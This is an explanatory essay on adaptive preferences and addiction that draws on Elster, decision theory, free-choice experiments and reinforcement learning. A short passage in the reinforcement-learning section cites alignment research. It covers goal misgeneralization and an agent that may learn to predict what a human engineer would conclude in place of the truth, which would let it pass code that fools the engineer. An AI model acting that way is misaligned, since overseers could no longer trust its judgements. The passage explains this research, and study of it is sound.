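# Adaptive Preferences and Addiction: How Circumstances Change What People Want

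## How to tell a change of goals from a change of behaviour

An adaptive preference is one that has changed because a person believes some options are out of reach. Addiction is usually described as continuing to pursue a drug or an activity despite serious harm to the rest of one's life. Adaptive preferences have been studied mostly by philosophers and economists, and addiction mostly by psychologists, doctors and neuroscientists, but both raise the question of whether circumstances can change what people want or only what they do.

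A woman who has wanted since childhood to fly airliners fails the eye test at nineteen. She is very upset for a year or two, but by thirty she thinks pilots lead dull lives and tells friends she would turn the job down. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter from a book first published in 1983. The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and declares them sour. In another case, a man with a trade and two children starts using opioids after a back injury. Two years later he has sold his tools, and he misses his daughter's birthday to meet a dealer.

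A goal is an outcome that someone pursues across different situations, adjusting their actions to reach it. In both cases the goal may have changed, or only the behaviour may have. She may still long to fly but have learnt to keep quiet about it, and he may still put his children first but fail, day after day, to act on that. The right help for each of them depends on whether the goal has changed.

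### Options, beliefs and rankings

The standard description of choice has three parts. The option set contains the outcomes actually open to a person. The person's beliefs are about which outcomes are open and which action leads to each. A ranking orders the outcomes from best to worst, and "preference" here means a ranking that the person would act on if all the outcomes were available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the orthodox view that beliefs and desires together determine what someone does, in small choices, such as between a bus and a taxi, and in much larger ones. Theorists usually require that the ranking cover every pair of outcomes and that anyone who ranks A above B and B above C also rank A above C.

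The ranking includes options a person cannot have, such as cars a shopper cannot afford. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, an assessment of Elster's work, points out that the terminology also implies that preferences are independent of what is possible: someone who prefers x to y while z is impossible should not reverse that preference when z becomes possible. Sour grapes can violate this assumption. Economists still have a practical reason to keep it, since they can trace a change in purchases to a change in prices only if tastes stay the same. Mongin also worries that Elster's account needs people to rank outcomes they have never experienced and perhaps cannot picture, as when a would-be pilot ranks flying an airliner, and it is unclear how far people can do this.

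The same change in behaviour can come from a change in a person's options, their beliefs or how they rank those options. Nadia, Tom and Ruth all used to drive to work and now take the bus. Nadia's options have changed, because petrol has gone up and her drive now costs £9 instead of £5. Tom falsely believes that the bridge on his route is shut for repairs, though it reopened in March. Only Ruth's ranking has changed. Her employer pays for her fuel and she knows the bridge is open, but driving no longer appeals to her. Counting cars on the bridge would not distinguish the three cases, because each means one fewer car.

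Nadia used to prefer driving to the bus and now does not, but her ranking is unchanged if the outcomes are described with their prices. She always ranked a £5 drive above the bus and the bus above a £9 drive. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* repeats the economist Kenneth Arrow's rule that the description of an outcome must include "everything that matters to the agent". But descriptions can also be too specific. If "driving last year" and "driving this year" count as different outcomes, no ranking ever changes, and Ruth's case can no longer be distinguished from Nadia's.

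### Four tests

Four interventions pull the commuters apart.

| Intervention | Nadia (price) | Tom (false belief) | Ruth (ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol returns to its old price | Drives again | Stays on the bus | Stays on the bus |
| A friend shows them the bridge is open | Stays on the bus | Drives again | Stays on the bus |
| They can pay £2 for a drive with free fuel and a guaranteed clear road | Pays | Pays | Declines |
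| Nobody intervenes, and they meet the obstacle alone | Hunts for cheaper petrol | Checks for news of the bridge | Sells the car |

In practice each test is messier than the table.

Restoring an option may not settle whether people's goals have changed, because they may keep a new behaviour even if their goals are the same. In February 2014, a 48-hour strike on the London Underground closed 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel card data to follow 18,113 commuters before, during and after the strike. Of these, 6,946 had made the same journey on all ten working days before it. By the end of the following week, when all the old routes were open again, the share of this group who had switched routes was up to 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had left their usual route during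 the strike than among the rest. Other ways of deciding whom the strike had disrupted gave a difference of between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

Larcom and colleagues think the strike taught commuters about better routes without changing what they wanted, which would make them like Tom. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map distorts distances most, and two days is very little time to form a habit. Fujii and Garling (2003), in *Development of Script-Based Travel Mode Choice After Forced Change*, attribute a similar result to habit, a response that a familiar situation triggers without fresh deliberation. Frequent drivers who switched to public transport during an eight-day freeway closure were still using it more a year later than drivers who had not switched. The drivers who switched may also have been more willing to do so in the first place. So when people don't return to their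 old behaviour, the reason could be new information, habit or a new ranking.

Even when someone returns to an old behaviour, it can be unclear whether their goals had changed, because some preference changes reverse when circumstances do, as Mongin notes in setting out Elster's classification. If the airline relaxes its eyesight rule and the woman applies the next morning, she may never have stopped wanting to fly, or the desire may have come back with the option. We could tell which only by finding out how she ranked the job before she heard about the new rule.

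Correcting the belief is the clearest test for Tom. It is less clear for the pilot, because "pilots lead dull lives" is itself a belief about the job. If she shadowed a crew for a month, decided the job wasn't dull, and wanted it again, that would show that her deeper preference for interesting work over dull work had not changed.

What people will pay or give up for an option shows how strongly they prefer it, as well as which option they prefer. The method in the Stanford Encyclopedia uses lotteries. Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Amsterdam is given the value 0 and Cardiff the value 1. Bangkok's value then comes from the gamble between those two that the person finds exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that gamble has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75. If the same test a year later gives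 0.4, the person values Bangkok less than before, relative to the other two.

However, the scale has no natural zero, so it measures only relative changes. The choices of the man on opioids might show that he now prefers the drug to an evening with his children, but not whether he values the drug more than he used to or everything else less.

The obstacle test goes back to the psychologist William James, in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reprints. Iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet. But if a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it for ever, whereas Romeo climbs a wall that separates him from Juliet. His end is fixed and he changes his path to reach it, while the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing is in the way. The test distinguishes goals from habits well. A man who reaches for a cigarette whenever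 he sits down with coffee, and forgets about it when the packet is empty, looks more like the filings. If he drives across town at midnight to find an open shop, he has a goal, at least for that night.

### Why a single choice settles nothing

Each test requires more than one observation, even without carelessness or noise. An act depends on both a person's beliefs and their preferences, and many combinations of the two produce the same act.

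*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* gives the example of a person who watches a coin land heads six times in a row. He then chooses to receive blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails he chooses the reverse. If he thinks that a run is due to end, as many people wrongly do, he is trying to get blueberries. If he thinks that runs continue, the same choices mean he prefers huckleberries. An observer who doesn't know which he believes can't tell from his choices which berry he prefers.

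*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) formally sets out the general result that ordinary choices cannot identify beliefs when the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world. Suppose two commuters value taking the bus at 0 whatever the traffic. The first thinks there is an 80% chance of a jam, and she values driving at −10 in a jam and +5 on a clear road. Driving has an expected value of 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 5 = −7, so she takes the bus. The second thinks there is only a 20% chance of a jam, but he values driving at −40 in a jam and +1.25 on a clear road. His expected value is 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 1.25 = −7, so he takes the bus too. One can always change the probability of each state and rescale the values in that state to compensate, so that every option keeps the same expected value. Ruling this out requires a further assumption, for instance that a pound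 is worth the same to the first commuter in a jam as on a clear road, so that her odds can be inferred from her bets on the traffic.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that models this ambiguity explicitly. It takes a simulated person's walk through a small grid of restaurants and works out which combinations of preference, belief and bias would make the walk likely. In one case the person takes a long route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding the doughnut shop on the direct route because she knows it would tempt her, or she may have set out for the noodle shop without knowing it had closed. The walk suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she firmly believed the noodle shop was open, but it gives no information about her taste for noodles if she knew it was closed. In another case the person eats doughnuts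 on two trips out of three, yet the program still gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because it allows for her being tempted when the doughnut shop is nearby. Evans and colleagues also mention the daily smoker who wishes to quit, whose smoking a model could predict very well while still being wrong about what he values.

One response is to give up on the hidden ranking. Revealed preference theory, long popular among economists, holds that preferences are just patterns in choice. On that view, if Ruth picks differently from the same options, her preference has changed, and there is nothing further to discover. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, thinks economists should abandon the notion as unclear, and Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against recent attempts to revive it. Beck reviews common objections,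 including the argument from belief, which Tom's case illustrates fairly well. He has the same options as before and now chooses the bus, just as Ruth does, and only his beliefs distinguish his case from hers. The theory still has defenders, at least for empirical economics. But most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices, and the question of whether circumstances change what people want only makes sense on something like that reading.

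### Learning from reward

The three-part description takes the ranking as given. Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that neuroscientists have borrowed to model addiction, offers an account of where values come from. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) defines the basic terms. A learner in a given state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, which is a number. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step further off counts for 90% as much.

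The learner does not know the true values, so it keeps an estimate V(s) for each state s and corrects it after every step. When it moves from s to a new state s′ and receives reward r, it computes a prediction error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

and then updates its estimate,

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.

The error is the gap between what the learner now has reason to expect and what it had predicted. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap to close at once. (Many neuroscientists think that dopamine carries a signal like δ in the brain.)

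Suppose a newcomer to a town walks through a café door, reaches the counter and gets a coffee worth 10. Nothing follows the coffee, so the value afterwards is 0. Both estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9.

| Visit | δ on leaving the door | V(door) becomes | δ on leaving the counter | V(counter) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

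On the first visit the coffee is a surprise, and only the counter gains value. On the second, moving from the door to the counter produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, although no reward arrives at that moment, and half of that error is added to the door's value. Value spreads backwards from the coffee to whatever reliably comes before it. With enough visits the counter's value settles at 10 and the door's at 9, and the errors shrink to zero.

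If the coffee machine breaks before the fourth visit, the counter's value drops from 8.75 to about 4.4 on that visit. The door's value still rises, to about 6.2, because its update uses the counter's value from before the drop. Value estimates lag when the world changes because they are records of past experience. They also combine how likely coffee is and how good it is into a single number, while the standard description keeps the two separate. A learner that has only these numbers can't use the news that the machine is broken, so it has to walk in and find out.

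### The reward and the goal

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay about a family of algorithms that adjust a policy directly, argues that such a learner need not end up pursuing reward. Behzadan and colleagues describe its objective in the usual way, as maximising an external reward signal, but on Turner's account reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the presses strengthen the computations for spotting and carrying rubbish, and the robot need not develop any interest in the button. Turner's test is a forced choice, much like the ones for the commuters, of whether the agent reliably takes reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward.

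Turner argues that agents trained with reward need not seek it. Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but it selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the target is the only red object in sight, training favours seeking red things exactly as much as seeking reward. Turner grants that mathematical theorems guarantee reward-maximising behaviour for some learners, but only under conditions such as trying everything, which would include cocaine. Some agents may still care about reward, and Turner thinks some people partly do, but an agent's goal cannot be inferred from its reward alone.

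The commuter problem also arises when the evidence is a training record instead of a single act. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives the example of a maze in which the cheese is usually in the corner. An agent that heads for the corner and one that heads for the cheese earn nearly the same reward until somebody moves the cheese. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict either the truth or what the human engineer would conclude, and these predictions differ only on code that fools the engineer.

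In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran the experiment with 108 agents, each trained in small mazes to reach one object, or one object and then another, with particular shapes and colours. They then put two objects in a maze together and counted which one each agent reached first, across 276 possible pairs and 100 mazes per pair. The training reward had not determined how an agent should choose between them. A model that gave each object a single score for each agent predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back from fitting, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the agents had something close to a consistent ranking, which depended more on shape than on colour because of the network rather than the reward.

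These are toy mazes, and an agent that confuses two shapes can look as though it values both. Even so, features that earned reward only in the first stage of training still attracted the agents somewhat after the second. Where the two target objects shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could considerably change the final ranking, so two agents trained on the same two rewards could choose differently between the same objects.

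## How wants adapt to what is available

The eye test took away one of the would-be pilot's options, but it is less obvious how it could have changed her ranking. Elster proposed a mechanism in a chapter in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) and developed it in *Sour grapes* (1983). In his account, she comes to believe that flying is out of reach but still wants to fly, and this strong, unsatisfied desire creates tension. The desire then weakens without her noticing, until both it and the tension are gone. She can then sincerely tell her friends that she would turn the job down.

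She never decides to stop wanting to fly. Elster attributes the change to something like a drive. His example is the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for how people ease the discomfort of conflicting attitudes.

People adapt their wants to what they believe is possible, and that belief may be wrong. Drawing partly on the historian Paul Veyne, Elster suggests that where few people rise in society, the rest assume they have no chance of rising, and that once rising becomes common enough, they expect it almost as a certainty. If so, people in a rigid society would give up on more than they have to.

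### Other ways to reach the same ranking

By thirty the woman ranks other jobs above flying, but her preference could have changed in several other ways. She might have learnt what pilots' lives are like. Elster illustrates this possibility with a farm labourer who prefers the countryside, moves to the city for work, and after a while prefers the city. He may have found out what city life offers, or he may have got used to it and resigned himself. Elster's test is to send him back to the countryside. He should still prefer the city if he learnt something, but prefer the countryside again if he adapted.

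Addiction complicates this test. Elster points out that preference changes caused by addiction are also sometimes irreversible, so a change that outlasts its cause need not come from learning. The man on opioids may still want the drug long after his back has healed and his dealer has left town. Addiction also differs from adaptation, which keeps people's wants within what they can get. Elster calls wants "addictive" when they keep exceeding what people can get, as when people chase ever more material goods and stay frustrated.

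Sometimes people deliberately close off options because of a preference they already have, which Elster calls precommitment. Some couples, for example, marry so that neither can leave on a whim. Others stay unmarried to be sure that their love isn't an adaptation to being stuck with each other. Precommitment and adaptation can also occur in the same marriage, since a couple who married for love may, years later, love each other only because they are married.

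Other people may also manipulate someone's wants for their own ends. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but Elster denies that this benefit explains the contentment. Following Veyne, he doubts that rulers can instil such attitudes on purpose. On his account, subjects adapt because constant frustration would be unbearable, and the benefit to rulers is accidental.

Adaptation also has an opposite, in which people want things because they can't have them. Elster imagines living in Paris and preferring London, then moving to London and preferring Paris. He thinks nobody could choose to have preferences like these.

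Wishful thinking is harder to separate from adaptation, because both relieve frustration. A man whose firm passes him over for promotion may say that his superiors fear his ability, which is a convenient belief about the situation, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is a change in what he values. Elster applies this distinction to *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study that found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that frequent promotions had given the men excessive hopes. Elster adds that men with poor prospects may have stopped wanting promotion, while better prospects released the others from that adaptation. The finding fits both explanations, and others have proposed that the men's expectations were reasonable.

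Finally, the man may decide to make good use of the free time that a less prestigious job leaves him. This is character planning, the deliberate reshaping of one's own wants that Stoic and Buddhist philosophers recommended. A person who does this acts on a second-order desire, a desire to have certain desires.

### Three jobs, one of them closed

Elster offers two rough signs that someone has adapted instead of planning. First, adaptation usually makes the option that is out of reach seem worse, whereas planning aims to make the remaining ones seem better. A man in an imperfect marriage may dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him (adaptation) or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him (planning). Second, adaptation tends to go too far, so people want less than they could have.

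Suppose the woman values flying at 9, aircraft engineering at 6 and teaching at 5. The scale sets unemployment at 0 and teaching at 5, assuming that her feelings about both stay the same throughout. The eye test rules out flying but leaves the other two jobs open. Years later, the airline relaxes its rule. Each cell in the table below gives her values for flying, engineering and teaching, in that order.

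| What happens to her | Before the test | While flying is closed | After the rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hides her longing | 9, 6, 5 | 9, 6, 5 | 9, 6, 5 |
| She adapts | 9, 6, 5 | 4, 6, 5 | 9, 6, 5 |
| She plans her character | 9, 6, 5 | 9, 9, 5 | 9, 9, 5 |
| She learns that flying is dull | 9, 6, 5 | 4, 6, 5 | 4, 6, 5 |

When the test rules out flying, the gap between flying and the best job still open to her is 9 − 6 = 3, which can stand for her frustration. If she adapts, her value for flying falls to 4, below teaching, which overshoots the 6 that would have closed the gap. If she plans, she closes the gap by learning to love engineering until it is worth 9 to her. Her best available job is then worth 9 instead of 6, which is why Elster thinks planning leaves people better off. He would still advise her to stop a little short, at 8 say, because he agrees with the philosopher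 Leibniz that some restlessness is essential to happiness.

When a woman comes to value engineering as much as flying, it can be hard to tell whether she has upgraded engineering or downgraded flying by asking about those two jobs alone. Asking her to compare flying with teaching can help. She will still rank flying well above teaching if she has upgraded engineering, but may not if she has downgraded flying.

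Elster also tentatively suggests a formal condition for autonomous preferences. If someone strictly prefers x to y under one option set, they should not strictly prefer y to x under another, though they may become indifferent between them. The planner meets this condition because the change is only to indifference between flying and engineering. The adapter violates it because she ranked flying above teaching and now ranks it below. In Elster's own example, a free civilian would rather be free than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once he is in the camp, he ranks being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last.

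However, the condition gives wrong results in both directions. The woman who learnt that flying is dull fails it too, with the same numbers as the adapter, although Elster does not object to learning. The adapter would have passed if her value for flying had stopped at 6, even though she still wouldn't have chosen or noticed the change. Elster accepts that in general one can separate adaptation from planning only by looking at how the want came about.

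The last column separates the learner from the adapter, but not the adapter from the woman who hid her longing. Elster also distinguishes between someone who has adapted to the new, larger set of options and someone who has stopped adapting. Both would rank flying first once it became available. The clearest evidence that someone has stopped adapting would be a new wish for something still out of reach, such as going into space.

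### Preferences that favour the status quo

Logicians have developed several theories of preference change, but *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes* observes that these do not explain adaptive preferences well. Economists have gone further by modelling particular kinds of change, with rather different results.

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker lets preferences depend on what a person already consumes. In his model, people tend to resist change, but once a change has happened they get used to it and resist any further change. Von Weizsäcker (2013) calls this preference conservatism in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*. Someone living with A may therefore prefer A to B, but prefer B to A after living with B.

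A simple version gives each place a fixed worth and adds a bonus of 2 for wherever the person lives now. Say the farm is worth 5, the town 6 and the city 9. A farmer values the farm at 5 + 2 = 7 and the town at 6, so he would rather stay. If he lived in the town, he would value it at 8 and the farm at 5, so he would rather stay there too. We therefore can't tell from his preferences which of the two is better for him. But the farmer would move to the city, because 9 is more than 7, and once there he would value it at 11 and not want to return.

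He also never ends up back where he started, because he moves only if the new place's fixed worth beats the old one's by more than 2, so the fixed worth rises with every move. Von Weizsäcker proves a general result of this kind. He defines an improvement sequence as a series of steps in which people prefer each new position to the last, and shows that if preferences are adaptive in his sense and meet some technical conditions, no such sequence leads back to its beginning. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, states that the converse also holds, so that if no improvement sequence is circular, the preferences are adaptive. In that case there is a fixed scale that works much like the fixed worth of the farm, town and city.

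If the bonus is changed to a penalty of 2, the person wants what they don't have. Suppose Paris and London are each worth 5. Someone living in Paris then values Paris at 3 and London at 5, so they move, and then they want to move back. Such preferences can also leave a person with less than they started with. In an example Elster takes from von Weizsäcker's earlier work, a person holds two goods and accepts any trade that gives them more of whichever they have less of. They start with 1/2 of one and 3/2 of the other, and move to 3/4 and 1/2, then to 1/4 and 3/4, then to 3/8 and 1/4. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after three of them the total has fallen from 2 to 5/8.

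Von Weizsäcker uses "adaptive" more broadly than Elster does. In his model, preferences can adapt even when no option is out of reach and nobody feels any tension, so a labourer who has grown fond of the city counts as well as one who has resigned himself to it. Elster thinks it matters little whether preferences respond to the option set or to a person's actual situation. But tension and unawareness are central to the mechanism Elster describes, and von Weizsäcker's model does not distinguish that mechanism from ordinary familiarity.

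The evidence that people have such preferences is also fairly loose. The 2013 paper treats the success of Western societies over several centuries as "proof" (the quotation marks are the author's), but many other things could explain that success. In his 2024 book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker argues that many experimental findings contradict fixed preferences and are consistent with his hypothesis. They could also be consistent with other kinds of preference change.

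### Choosing what to want

In Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, people take a more active part. They adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences, and they differ in mindset flexibility, meaning how much weight they give to the worldview they expect to have as against the one they have now. If α is a person's current worldview, α′ a possible new one, and z(α′) what they would do under it, the appendix has them choose the α′ that maximises

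(1 − λ)U(α′, z(α′)) + λU(α, z(α′)).

U(α′, z(α′)) is how good the new life would look to the person after their worldview changes, and U(α, z(α′)) is how good it looks under their current worldview. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the current worldview, so a flexible person has a low λ. For a choice between two actions, Bernheim and colleagues (2020) prove that the best worldview is always at one of the two extremes, depending on which side of a threshold the person starts. Two people who start only slightly apart can therefore end up with opposite worldviews.

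The three jobs show how losing an option could cause such a change. Suppose the woman can be adventurous or settled. When she is adventurous, she values flying, engineering and teaching at 9, 6 and 5, as before. When she is settled, she values them at 4, 5 and 9. She starts out adventurous, with λ = 0.5.

While flying is an option, she can stay adventurous and fly, which scores 9. Becoming settled and teaching would score 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, so she stays adventurous. After the eye test rules out flying, her best option if she stays adventurous is engineering, which scores 6. Becoming settled and teaching still scores 7, so she changes her outlook and becomes a teacher. A less flexible woman, with λ = 0.8, would score only 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8 by becoming settled and teaching, so she would stay adventurous and become an engineer.

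Then the airline relaxes its rule. The teacher now judges partly by her settled preferences, and teaching scores 9. Becoming adventurous again and flying would score 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5, so she stays settled and keeps teaching. Elster's adapter would apply to the airline. The difference comes partly from the numbers in the example, but it shows that preferences someone chose because an option closed need not change back when it reopens.

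### Whether she has to be unaware of it

The woman in this last example chose her new outlook, which makes her more like a character planner than an adapter. Elster approves of planning and thinks adaptation undermines autonomy, so he needs a clear distinction between them. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three ways of drawing that distinction in *Sour grapes* and rejects them all.

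In places Elster describes adaptation as purely causal and planning as consciously engineered. Colburn replies that plans have causes too. Elsewhere Elster seems to distinguish adaptation from planning by saying that adaptation is unconscious. That is more plausible, but most ordinary wants also arise unconsciously. Hardly anyone deliberately cultivates a desire for sleep at the end of the day, and it would be odd to call the desire less their own for that reason.

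Colburn spends longest on Elster's remark that drives shape adaptive preferences while higher-order preferences shape planned ones. He objects with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. If that wish wins, she has planned her character by this criterion, yet the wish may itself be an adaptation to a society with few openings for independent women. The criterion also misses some cases of planning, because planning doesn't always require a higher-order preference. For example, a person who is always hungry may deliberately acquire a taste for cheap food so as to eat more of it.

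Colburn's own answer is that adaptation is covert. An influence is covert if it explains a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. In an example he borrows, a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and the audience then want ice cream and think they want it for its taste. If they find out about the adverts, they may come up with other reasons for wanting it, or they may see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the adverts alone no longer explain a desire they sincerely stand by. Similarly, the fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he realises that he thinks so only because he can't reach them. Tiredness isn't a covert influence, because a tired person who learns exactly why she is tired still wants to go to bed.

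This criterion is better than the other three because it doesn't treat every want that arises unnoticed as suspect, but it is awkward to apply. Someone could point out to the would-be pilot that her low opinion of the job dates from the year she failed the test. If she answers that the hours are terrible anyway, she may have held that reason all along or just thought of it, and pointing out the timing may itself have changed why she has the preference.

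Many people are also half aware that they are adapting their wants. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, mentions people who tell themselves to grow up or who burn old photographs. They are far from Stoic discipline, but the influence on them is hardly hidden. Some entirely open changes are still troubling. Colburn notes the philosopher David Zimmerman's worry about people whose options have shrunk drastically and who deliberately eliminate the desires that make them unhappy. Because this change isn't covert, Colburn's distinction groups them with people who plan their changes, although he allows that planning need not support autonomy.

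Luc Bovens looks instead at the content of the preferences. As Colburn summarises his view, an adapter changes her preference for a particular thing without reasoning about things of that type, whereas a planner typically adjusts her reasons as well. The would-be pilot who adapts might lose interest in flying but still admire skilled, responsible work that involves travel, and be thrilled at the idea of captaining a ship. Her ranking of the pilot's job would then no longer match her reasons. If she had planned the change, she would have come to care less about travel and more about being home in the evenings, so captaining a ship would have lost its appeal too.

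That gives a test that doesn't require access to anyone's unconscious, and it probably picks out many real cases. Zimmerman objects that the focus on content is misplaced and makes Bovens overlook some important forms of adaptation. For instance, a person's reasons could drift along with her ranking without her noticing, leaving her with a perfectly consistent outlook that she didn't choose.

### The fox's mistake

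The fox is not a very good example of a changed desire, because he changes his mind about the grapes themselves. In the La Fontaine version that Elster places at the head of his chapter in *Sour grapes*, the grapes have red skins and look ripe, but the starving fox declares them too green. He still likes sweet grapes and dislikes sour ones as much as before, so his ranking is intact and he is closer to Tom, who takes the bus because he thinks the bridge is shut. Elster concedes that this fox is deluded in his perception of the grapes. Breakey adds that the fox has no evidence at all for his new belief, which is about what the grapes are like for anybody and not only about what he wants. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, whom Elster also quotes, remarks that the fox's conclusion would be good Buddhism if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about its object.

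A fox whose desire had really changed would agree that the grapes were ripe and sweet but no longer want them. If someone handed him a bunch, he might taste one, admit that it was delicious, and leave the rest. Similarly, the would-be pilot could spend a month with a crew, find the job as exciting as she had imagined at twelve, and still prefer to do something else.

Breakey thinks that in Elster's examples the old desire usually survives. People work up scorn or resentment towards what they can't have and habitually think about its defects, which hides the desire without removing it. This would explain why adaptation is so often negative, why it overshoots and why it reverses so quickly, since once the option is open again people can drop the scorn and admit they wanted it all along. Breakey does believe that people can lose a desire because it is unlikely to be satisfied. He calls this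 Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans who advised it, and allows that it may range from carefully deliberate to largely unconscious.

If Breakey is right, the adapter valued flying at 9 throughout, and the 4 in the table reflects only how she talked and felt about it.

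## Experiments on devaluing what is out of reach

If Breakey is right that people who adapt still want what they disparage, an experiment should be able to show this. A researcher could put something out of people's reach, ask what they think of it, and then give it to them. Few psychologists have done this. Most have studied the much smaller loss of giving up one option when choosing between two.

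The researchers started from Festinger's theory that people change their minds to ease cognitive dissonance, which can come from what they have done as well as from conflicting attitudes. Suppose Maya has just picked a poster of a harbour over one of a garden. Every good point of the garden poster now counts against her choice, so she will feel better if she thinks less of that poster.

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm tested this with a method now called the free-choice design. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate the set again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists add the rise and the fall and call the total the spread. For about fifty years they took a positive spread as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

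### How ratings spread when no preference moves

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen showed that the ratings could spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose the harbour poster is always worth 6 to Maya and the garden poster 4, but each rating she gives is equally likely to be a point too high or a point too low. In the first round she happens to rate the harbour too low and the garden too high. Both get a 5, and the experimenter concludes that she likes them equally.

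She then chooses the harbour, because she does like it better. In the second round she makes new errors, and four outcomes are equally likely.

| Harbour, second rating | Garden, second rating | Rise in harbour | Fall in garden | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The average spread is 2 points, although Maya's preferences never changed. Her choice showed which poster she had liked better all along, and the experimenter used that choice to decide which rating should rise. If she had tossed a coin instead, the garden would have counted as the chosen poster half the time. The average spread would have been −2 in those cases and 2 in the others, or 0 overall.

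Chen and Risen offer a general proof, which assumes that ratings and choices both depend at least partly on preferences and that ratings contain some error. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that the theorem is incorrect as stated, though they showed that it holds in a particular case. Even without the general theorem, examples like Maya's show that a spread need not mean a change of preference.

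A control group doesn't necessarily help. Brehm and others compared choosers with people who rated everything twice and never chose. But about a quarter of choosers typically pick the item they had rated lower, and researchers left these people out of the comparison. This removed the people whose first ratings were most likely to be wrong from the choosers but not from the control group.

The finer details of the old results don't show that choosing changes preferences either. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated thousands of experiments on imaginary people with fixed preferences. The ratings of the chosen and rejected items still spread clearly apart after difficult choices, but hardly at all after easy ones. When both items were attractive, most of the spread came from the rejected item's rating falling, and when both were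 unattractive, most of it came from the chosen item's rating rising. Dissonance theory predicts all of this, and psychologists had counted such patterns as evidence for it.

### Designs that avoid the problem

One remedy is to have people choose only after they have rated everything twice. Their choice still reveals what they like, but it can't have caused any earlier change in their ratings. Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art postcards twice. Every student also chose between the cards they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice between the two rankings, and half made it after both. The two cards moved apart by an average of 2.20 places for students who had already chosen, and by 1.75 places for those who didn't yet know they would be asked to choose. The difference was not statistically significant.

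Those students had made a dozen choices to get one poster, so perhaps they had little to rationalise. In a second experiment, Chen and Risen told 100 students that they would definitely get the poster they picked. The average was 1.94 places for students who chose first and 0.94 for those who chose last, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.06). If the estimates are right, about half of the apparent effect existed before anyone chose.

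Another remedy is to make the choice blind, so that it can't reveal what people already preferred. In an experiment that Izuma and Murayama review, people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up for two thousandths of a second, but the screen actually showed strings of nonsense letters. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked, but their ratings didn't change when a computer chose for them. This makes it harder to use these experiments as evidence about sour grapes. The fox didn't choose to go without the grapes, and the would-be pilot didn't choose to fail her eye test, so both are closer to the people whose computer chose for them. The comparison is limited, though, because those people had lost very little.

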